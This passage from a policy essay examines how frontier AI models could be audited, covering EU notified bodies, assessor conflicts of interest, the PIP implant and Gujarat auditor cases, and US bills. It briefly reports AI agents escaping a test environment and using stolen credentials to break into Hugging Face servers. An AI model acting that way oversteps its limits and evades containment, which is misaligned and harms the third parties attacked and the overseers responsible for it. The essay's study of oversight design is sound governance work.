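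The Code was finished quickly partly because it sets no common pass mark. Each signatory defines, justifies and applies its own levels of acceptable risk. An assessor working from the Code could check whether a signatory kept to its own criteria, but two signatories could both pass while accepting very different risks. Turning the Code into a harmonised standard without changing this would give legal protection to whatever risk levels the signatories had chosen.

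### Who should set the limit?

It is a political question how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should bear in return for a useful product. Critics of EU standard-setting object that private organisations answer such questions in committees few citizens have heard of. Companies can pay engineers to attend meetings for years, which most charities and universities can't afford. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the committee writing the AI Act's standards came from companies or consultancies.

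The objection is strongest where a choice looks purely technical. EU lawmakers set limits on the tar and nicotine that cigarettes may emit, but the law requires emissions to be measured by methods from ISO, the international standards organisation. In these methods, a machine smokes the cigarette with the tiny ventilation holes in its filter left open, whereas smokers cover many of the holes with their fingers and lips. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued before the Court of Justice that a more realistic method gave results at least twice as high, and that the tobacco industry had influenced the ISO method. The Court upheld the law in 2022. The number of attempts or the reasoning budget allowed in a test of a frontier model could weaken a strict limit in the same way.

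The standards system limits companies' influence in several ways. Since a reform in 2022, only national standards bodies may make the main decisions on standards that the European Commission requests, so companies can write drafts but cannot approve them on their own. The EU also pays for organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to take part. In its CRA request, the Commission requires committee members to disclose their interests in writing and the standards organisations to report on how they involved smaller companies, civil society and open-source developers. These measures help, but national delegations often include people from the same companies, and members who disclose an interest can still act on it.

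The Commission's power to refuse or restrict a standard's citation is a more effective check. EN 18031 lets users go without a password, and the Commission denied the presumption of conformity to products that allow this. Member states and the European Parliament can also object formally to a harmonised standard, which can lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw its citation. These checks depend on officials understanding the text well enough to find a weak clause, which in a standard for frontier models might be hidden in the instructions for running a test.

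The Commission could also write the rules itself as common specifications. The AI Act allows this for both the duties on general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but only once the standards process has failed, as under the CRA. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft. The public would then know who was responsible for the limit and could hold them to account, which is hard to do with a committee of industry volunteers.

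Companies would still have influence, because the Commission has few evaluators of its own and would need the companies' data and often their experts. It could reduce that dependence by setting the few limits on acceptable risk itself and leaving most of the methods to the standards organisations, with independent evaluators on the committees. Before it could set those limits, researchers would have to measure quantities such as uplift far more precisely. Until then, assessors would have to judge each model on the evidence and give their reasons, so their independence from the developer matters more than it does for a laboratory that tests helmets.

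## Can assessors paid by the developer be trusted?

A manufacturer under the CRA chooses and pays its own notified body. This saves public money and lets manufacturers pick an assessor that knows their kind of product. But an assessor that refuses a certificate may lose the customer, and one known for leniency may attract more. This conflict of interest would be stronger in frontier AI, which has so few developers that an assessor could hardly afford to lose one as a customer.

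### The CRA's independence rules

Article 39 of the CRA, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in its online edition of the Act, sets these limits:

- Notified bodies and their staff may not design, make, sell, install or maintain the products they assess.
- They may not do other work that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy.
- The pay of senior managers and assessors may not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results.
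- They must be free from any pressure, especially financial pressure, that might influence the outcome.

If a notified body breaks these rules, the notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission must investigate whenever someone raises doubts about a body's competence. The notifying authority must also be independent. It may not sell assessments or advice, and the people who examine a candidate may not decide whether to designate it.

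These rules protect individual assessors from financial pressure better than they protect the companies that employ them. An assessor earns the same salary whether a product passes or fails, but the company still needs repeat business from the manufacturer.

Several of the rules would be weaker in a market with about ten developers. If a customer leaves over a critical report, a notified body with 200 similar customers loses 0.5% of its income, while an AI auditor with four loses 25% and might have to dismiss the people who wrote the report. The threat of losing a designation would also be weak if only three or four auditors were competent, because withdrawing one auditor's designation would create a queue for the others.

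Article 41 could cause another problem, because a notified body can subcontract work only if the manufacturer agrees. AI auditors will often need outside specialists, and a developer could use this rule to keep out a virologist known for harsh judgements.

The shortage of assessors also makes it harder for a developer to replace an auditor it dislikes, because the others may be fully booked. This protects auditors only where the law requires an audit, since a developer can otherwise go without one.

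### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with a cheap silicone gel instead of the one in its approved file. According to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, PIP sold nearly a million defective implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, and there were an estimated 400,000 victims. France's medicines regulator uncovered the fraud when it inspected the company in March 2010.

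PIP's notified body was the German assessor TÜV Rheinland. By 2004 at the latest, the EU had placed breast implants in its highest class of medical devices. TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design file and inspect the company periodically. It could also arrive unannounced and test products. The failure of this combination at PIP is a warning for AI audits because it closely resembles module H1, the option in EU product law that would suit frontier models best.

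TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*).

PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that the auditors had access to accounts showing this. In a companion case, an appeal court had found that the auditors should have spotted the discrepancy during a three-day audit in November 2004.

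The auditors did record serious and recurring departures from the approved quality system, for example in sterilisation and complaint handling. But they played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. According to the Cour de cassation, they also grew steadily closer to the company.

The case does not prove that the fee caused this leniency. PIP deliberately deceived its assessor, and in 2016 an appeal court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for aggravated fraud and for swindling TÜV. Years of visits to the same company might also have made the auditors more lenient, even if a public fund had paid them.

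### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that a look at PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the country's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. The Court's answer in 2017 had three parts:

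- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- Its role was to protect patients, but national law determined whether it owed them compensation for its failures.

French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, according to a note by the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned that decision and sent the case to Paris. The Paris appeal court found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006.

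In May 2023, the Cour de cassation made the finding of liability final and rejected the Paris court's time limit, because the warning signs in the gel purchases dated from before 2006. It sent the unresolved claims to an appeal court in Lyon. In two further rulings in 2024, it held that a certifier could be liable for failing to carry out inspections that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

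The threat of being sued should make assessors more careful, but it is a weak threat when lawsuits take this long. By 2023 PIP had been in liquidation for years, and TÜV's lawyer complained that the courts were pursuing TÜV, which had checked the procedures, because PIP had cheated and was now gone.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits, which were previously optional, at least once every five years and to test samples during them. The French medical journal Prescrire expected the stronger powers to take several years to have an effect. The CRA does not include unannounced visits, even as an option.

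An auditor of frontier models would need records that serve the same purpose as the gel invoices. Computing records are the closest match because they can reveal an undeclared training run. If the law required auditors to compare these records with the declared runs, auditors would not have to risk a developer's goodwill by suggesting the comparison.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Better evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where highly polluting factories have had to hire environmental auditors since 1996. The rules looked strict. They limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed auditors to be decertified for a false report.

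Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often reported readings they had not taken.

With the state's pollution regulator, they tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

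1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings during unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

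To rank the auditors, Duflo and colleagues calculated a difference for each pollutant:

Difference = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, which puts all the pollutants on the same scale. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would score zero.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. The table shows the results for suspended particles, an air pollutant. Dishonest auditors tended to report values a little below the limit, which look plausible and attract no attention.

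| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found in back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants where the central fund paid them. This suggests that the old system had corrupted ordinary auditors, and that finding more honest ones would not have solved the problem.

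Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. Honest audits therefore improved behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

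Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though the benefit depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

### How far the result carries over

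The central finding probably applies to AI, because auditors in any industry have a reason to please the clients they depend on. Gujarat already had certification, workload limits, compulsory rotation and penalties on paper, but auditors still filed false reports. Article 39 of the CRA consists largely of similar rules.

Back-checks would be harder to apply to frontier models than to the plants in Gujarat, where there were hundreds of plants and chance errors in the readings tended to cancel out. With 40 frontier releases a year, a 20% sample would mean eight back-checks. That is fewer than two for each of five audit firms, far too few to rank them for a bonus. A better plan would be to repeat a small part of every audit, such as one biology test and one cyberattack test, chosen after the auditor has submitted its results.

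AI audits also depend more on judgement than pollution audits do. Two laboratories measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar results, but two AI auditors can run the same test on the same model with the same settings and still reasonably disagree about whether the result is acceptable or whether the company's safety staff have enough authority. Back-checks are therefore much better at revealing that an auditor invented a test result than that it was too generous in its judgement.

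Random assignment would also need adjusting, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is costly. Three years might be a reasonable compromise. If assignments lasted much longer, the auditors might grow as close to the developer as TÜV's did to PIP.

A small market might have one advantage. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives to protect their reputation, even when their clients hire them. But they add that American experience shows this isn't enough without a regulator.

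### What AI evaluators depend on

Evaluators of frontier models depend on developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers take part voluntarily, so an evaluator must stay on good terms with them to see the next model. The evaluator may feel pressure to leave out a damaging finding even if nobody asks it to. Bad publicity adds to this pressure, because a developer hurt by one critical report has less reason to agree to another evaluation.

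Since the evaluator's contract is usually confidential, readers of a favourable report can't tell whether the developer had a right to approve it. Philanthropists fund part of the work, which makes evaluators less dependent on developers' fees, but they still depend on developers for access.

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) reserves the term "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the developer, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups. It calls audits under contract "second-party" and warns of "audit washing", in which auditors cater to their clients' interests. A notified body paid by a manufacturer would probably count as a second party under this definition.

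Auditors without a contract are freer to criticise, but they usually see little of the model or its data and do their work after release. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want the law to give these auditors access. They would then be a useful check on official auditors, but could not replace them before release, when only a few people under strict secrecy can see the most sensitive evidence.

The evidence of bias in AI evaluations is mostly about incentives. Nobody has run back-checks like Gujarat's on these evaluations, so nobody knows how often evaluators soften their reports. Evaluators do sometimes publish unwelcome findings, as METR and the UK AI Security Institute did in 2026.

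### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on the developer's employees, who know where the problems are. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute is partly about contact with METR, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

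OpenAI brought in METR to investigate an incident the company disclosed in July. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR published its report in late August.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, saying that they concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The researchers denied mishandling information in an open letter a week later, and OpenAI replied the next day. The two sides disagree about the reason:

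- **OpenAI** says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It calls this a "breach of trust" and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".
- **The researchers** say OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

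OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, including from its own staff, and employees aren't all entitled to give an auditor anything they like.

Whichever account is correct, the case matters for audits because interviews are an important part of them at AAL-2 and above, and employees who do not know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say as little as possible. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

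The CRA's chapter on notified bodies does not protect a manufacturer's employees who talk to assessors. Whistleblower laws may not protect them either, because an engineer who answers an auditor's routine question is not necessarily reporting a danger. An audit law could fill the gap by treating anything an employee gives the auditor through an agreed secure channel as authorised. The developer could still punish leaks outside that channel.

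### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Each would reduce some of the pressure on auditors but also has drawbacks.

If a regulator assigned auditors, developers could not shop for a lenient one. Article 75 of the AI Act already provides for this in a few cases. If the law also required developers to give the assigned auditor access, the auditor would no longer need the company's goodwill to examine its next model.

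If the regulator assigned auditors, it would have to know which ones are competent in which subjects, and a poor match could waste weeks. Developers would need a right to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as recent work on a rival's secret project, but they should not be able to reject one merely for being strict. Assigning auditors also gives the regulator power over them, which a government could misuse to favour a national champion.

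**A levy on developers** would fund the audits without any developer paying its assessor directly. Based on the earlier estimates of staff time and rates, thorough yearly audits of ten developers and limited audits of 40 releases would cost about $27 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work as back-checks would bring the total to about $32 million, or $3.2 million per developer.

That is about 0.6% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year and 0.02% for one that earns $20 billion. A levy proportional to revenue would be easier on small companies. The main difficulty is setting the auditors' fees. If the fund paid too little, auditors would skip necessary work, as they did in Gujarat, and if it paid whatever they asked, they would have no reason to work efficiently.

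**Payment by insurers** appeals to Brundage and colleagues because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. (Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, a firm in this field.) This argument is strongest for common and moderate losses, such as data breaches. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit of the worst risks. An insurer that demanded stricter audits could also lose customers to its competitors.

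Business customers such as hospitals and banks could pay too. They want the model to work reliably, but each would prefer that the others pay for the audit. Misuse of the model can also harm people who never use it.

An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has a reason to assess it leniently, whoever pays for the audit. A cooling-off period that bars auditors from taking such jobs for a year or two would help, but it would worsen the shortage of auditors. The fund could reduce this effect by paying people part of their salary while they wait.

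**A body that inspects the auditors** could carry out the back-checks, read the auditors' working papers and remove auditors who do bad work. But it would have to recruit from the same small group of people as the auditors, and its inspectors could grow too close to those they inspect. Duflo and colleagues raise this possibility for Gujarat, where two years of data could not show whether the engineering colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

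Assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers would come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, provided that someone also repeats part of each audit. The levy would be small compared with what leading developers earn. Taking away developers' choice of auditor would be harder. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where someone other than the client hired the auditor, so lawmakers would have few examples to copy.

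## Would another form of oversight work better?

Assigning auditors and paying them from a levy would repair the notified-body design but keep its basic structure. Private firms would still assess the product, a public authority would supervise the firms, and the maker could not sell without a certificate. Four other designs depart further from the CRA. A government agency could do the testing itself, private auditors could answer to a much stronger overseer, licensed private regulators could compete for developers' business, or the law could drop the pre-release audit and rely on disclosure and lawsuits.

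### Government as examiner

A public agency can hold classified information about weapons, does not depend on a developer's fees and can have the legal power to refuse a release. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines when governments do this kind of work themselves. It covers nine inspection systems, nearly all American, for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and other products and services.

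An audit can be divided into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In the industries studied, public bodies did more of this work where the risk was uncertain, outsiders could suffer severe harm, checking a company's claims was expensive, the information was sensitive or a few companies dominated. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private assessors collect and judge the evidence and the government evaluates only the assessors, much as under the CRA.

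Frontier AI has all of these features. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, particularly those that need white-box or gray-box access. Private firms, under public oversight, could run black-box tests and conduct governance and security audits, which are routine in other industries. The EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this, paid from public money and industry fees.

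The study describes who audits but does not measure whether any of the nine systems works well. Some of its measures are crude. For example, it gauges public concern about an industry's risks by counting Google News results. Public bodies also do less of the auditing in aviation than the study suggests. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, including on the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An agency that is short of engineers ends up relying on the company it oversees.

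The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American agency that tests frontier models, is very short of money. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls that too small for systematic assessments. By the estimates used earlier, a thorough yearly audit of each of ten developers and a limited audit of each release would cost about $27 million, so the entire budget would pay for a little over half of this work. It would be just enough for five developers if the agency did nothing else.

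A small market is therefore the best argument for a government examiner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, the government could assess models faster and more independently than private firms that still have to be set up. It also warns about the deadline in the framework it reviewed, which would require a CAISI evaluation before release but let a developer go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. If CAISI were underfunded, it would often miss the deadline, and developers could release models without a completed evaluation.

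### Approval on the model of medicines

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended in its 2023 report *Safe before sale* that regulators of the most capable models learn from the US Food and Drug Administration. (Stein co-wrote the report, so it is not independent support for the 2024 study.) A drug company must give the agency evidence before the first trial in people and again before sale, and the agency can stop it at either point if the evidence is too weak. Under such a system, an AI developer might need approval before its own staff used a model widely, as well as before release.

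Medicines are easier to assess than frontier models because a trial can compare how many patients recover or die with and without the drug. No such count exists for the risk that a model will help someone start an epidemic. Drug approval is also slow. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new medicine within ten months of accepting the application, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

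Third Way also compares frontier models with cars, which it says the United States vets before they reach the public. This comparison is weak because American carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator mostly tests cars already on sale.

The US government has begun to act as an informal licensor. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but started with a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July 2026, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Third Way calls this ad hoc governance because the White House decides through executive orders and export control directives. Officials who act informally do not have to publish their criteria, so developers cannot prepare properly and the public cannot tell whether a decision was based on safety or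 politics.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills would give federal oversight a legal basis, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them rely on private assessors called independent verification organisations.

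| Bill | Who would test | Main control over models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without government approval | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and power to block a release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
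| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan has revised the July version, which was still in committee in September |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to medicine law. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies. Under his bill, the government would decide on approval but depend on private assessors' tests for much of its evidence.

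The SAFE AI Act would do the most to build expertise inside government. Its sponsors argue that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally as well as before release, closing the gap left by a law that applies only at sale.

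Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views. For this reason, the US nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues call the strongest of the three bills, would also start slowly. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

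The FRONTIER Act resembles the CRA most, because it has tiers and private assessors under public supervision. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the July version:

- A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check each year that it follows the framework.
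- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that this tier holds roughly five companies.

The verifier would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to calculate either the benefits or the risk, so two competent verifiers could disagree completely. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could order the model suspended. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

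A frontier model, unlike a firewall under the CRA, would go onto the market unless the Secretary could justify stopping it. That is a much weaker check before release, even though the verifier could access unredacted records at any time.

The office that would license verifiers is another weak point, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues. A licensing system needs officials who can recognise a bad verifier, and Congress can easily give the office its duties without the budget to carry them out.

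### Private auditors under a strong overseer

Brundage and colleagues would leave the audits to private firms but put a powerful "auditor of auditors" above them. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and reads the files behind individual audits. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies, which fund the board through a compulsory fee.

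This division of labour suits a field with few experts. Private firms can raise salaries and hire faster than a ministry, while the overseer needs only enough specialists to check a sample of the firms' work. A single overseer would also apply one standard to the whole market, whereas the EU relies on separate national authorities.

The accounting board's record supports both sides. The board found serious gaps in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, meaning that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence for part of it. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately select many risky ones. The result is still poor after two decades of inspections, but without them nobody outside the firms would have known about the gaps.

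In 2019, the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits that the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, planned to inspect. The leaks came through people who had moved, or hoped to move, from the board to the firm. An overseer for frontier AI would run the same risk.

Accounting inspectors can also compare an audit with detailed accounting rules. Inspectors of frontier AI audits would have no comparable rules.

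The United States is about to try company-appointed auditors without such an overseer. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. If one company hires a strict auditor and another a lenient one, readers will have trouble telling from the reports which auditor was strict.

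### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, begin with two faults in existing regulation. Governments cannot turn broad goals into technical rules quickly enough for AI, and when they leave the job to industry's standard-writers, people whom nobody elected make decisions about values. Their proposal, first published in 2019, separates the two tasks:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low number of accidents with self-driving cars.
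2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. The government requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulators compete for customers, and the government audits them against the outcome.

Unlike a notified body, which applies requirements and standards that others wrote, a private regulator would write its own requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. It could compete with other private regulators by inventing better methods. For example, it might build software that constantly samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI handled them. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to develop such technology. They also expect private regulators to work in many countries, obtaining a licence in each.

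Supporters of licensed verifiers make a similar argument. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government should not simply fund CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet." On this view, several firms trying different methods will find good tests sooner than one agency. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed in law because good practice keeps changing.

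According to the same article, states are already building voluntary markets of this kind for everyday risks such as unreliable business software. An early version of SB 813, a bill California considered in 2025, offered developers a defence in court if a licensed private body had certified their model. Such a defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

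Competition between private assessors has produced bad assessments before. Credit rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities, 83% of which it later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark would answer that the government must audit private regulators against real outcomes and withdraw the licences of those that fail. That could work for harms that happen every day, such as credit card fraud.

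Catastrophes are too rare for such a check. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if no accident has happened in n years of observation, the yearly risk could still be as high as:

Highest plausible risk ≈ 3 / n

Suppose five developers operate for four years without a catastrophe. After those 20 developer-years, the yearly risk per developer could still be about 15%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for five companies. A government could count near misses instead, such as AI agents that escape from a test environment. But it would depend on companies to report them, and a private regulator would have a commercial reason not to search for them thoroughly.

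Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who proposed regulatory markets for AI, say that such markets will not work in all circumstances. Frontier AI looks like one of the harder cases, because the private regulators would compete for so few customers. Anthropic, where Clark works, would be one of them.

Protecting verifiers from liability would make this worse. A June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act would have done so, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would accept work that could bankrupt them over an honest mistake. But complete protection would also cover verifiers as careless as TÜV was with PIP's breast implants.

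### Disclosure and liability without an audit

Under the fourth alternative, the developer decides when to release a model but must by law publish its safety plans and report incidents, and victims can sue. Developers know their models best, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. The state does not have to guess in advance which test matters. Lawmakers can then learn from incident reports where the real problems are and base later rules on that experience.

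California considered requiring audits before it chose disclosure. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to assess risks and adopt safeguards, subject to third-party auditing, before releasing a model. It would also have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and the state passed its disclosure law the next year.

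Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million. A safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the developer's expected loss by only $100 million, so a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

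Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their loss. That may be fairly easy when an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and leaves records, but it would be much harder after an epidemic if investigators never found out who made the pathogen. The SAFE AI Act would help in cases like the break-in by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to stop releases, so its drafters evidently did not want to rely on lawsuits alone.

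A simpler weakness of disclosure is that the developer writes the report. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Senate leaders in a letter with other organisations that companies had not been fully transparent about loss of control over unreleased models. The signatories want mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government. They are campaigning for regulation, but the developer controls the evidence regardless of their motives. Nobody learns from an incident that the company doesn't notice or decides is not serious enough to report.

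### The case against compulsory audits before release

Opponents of mandatory audits make three main arguments, which apply to both notified bodies and government examiners. The first is that audits protect the leading companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever a developer earns. One thorough audit and four limited ones would cost an estimated $2.7 million a year, which is 9% of revenue for a start-up earning $30 million but a very small share for a leading developer. Large companies can also employ people to influence the rules. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and Google's share of that business grew.

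Politicians who support the FRONTIER Act reply that thresholds can spare small firms. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that tying the duties to large AI investments leaves smaller companies free to build new technology. An investment threshold meets the objection about cost, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. It would be better to cover such models and pay for their audits with a levy on the largest developers.

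Thresholds also don't prevent lobbying. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. Hashim favours strong regulation, and this shapes his reading of the draft. But the episode shows that even a company known for its interest in safety will try to write the rules it must follow, and it can do so under any of the five designs.

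Opponents also object that audits delay releases, and that nobody counts the people who would have benefited from a model while it waited for approval. Phased access and auditing the developer in advance would shorten the wait but not remove it, so an audit is justified only if the possible harm is large enough to outweigh weeks of lost use. That is plausible for a handful of frontier models and much less so for the hundreds below them, so a good method of sorting models matters to both sides.

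The most serious objection is that an audit would certify something nobody can yet measure. Newsom warned in his veto that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A certificate based on weak tests could do the same. A developer might also show it to a court as proof of care, which would reduce the developer's legal risk without making the public safer.

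Supporters of audits can reply that this is a reason to change what auditors claim, since an auditor can report its findings at a stated assurance level without calling the model safe. Supporters can also argue that the alternatives have the same problem. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, an official deciding whether to block a release, and a developer writing its public risk report all need to know how dangerous the model is. The objection therefore counts heavily against a pass-or-fail certificate, but not against having competent outsiders examine the model.

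### The five designs compared

The table describes each design in its pure form, although the bills in Congress mix them.

| | Notified bodies, as in the CRA | Government examiner | Private auditors with a strong overseer | Competing private regulators | Disclosure and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A private assessor that the state has designated | A public agency | The developer, after the auditor's opinion | A licensed private regulator, within goals the government sets | The developer; courts judge it later |
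| Who pays | The manufacturer | Taxpayers, industry fees or both | Usually the developer | The developer, as a customer | The developer, for its own tests and any damages |
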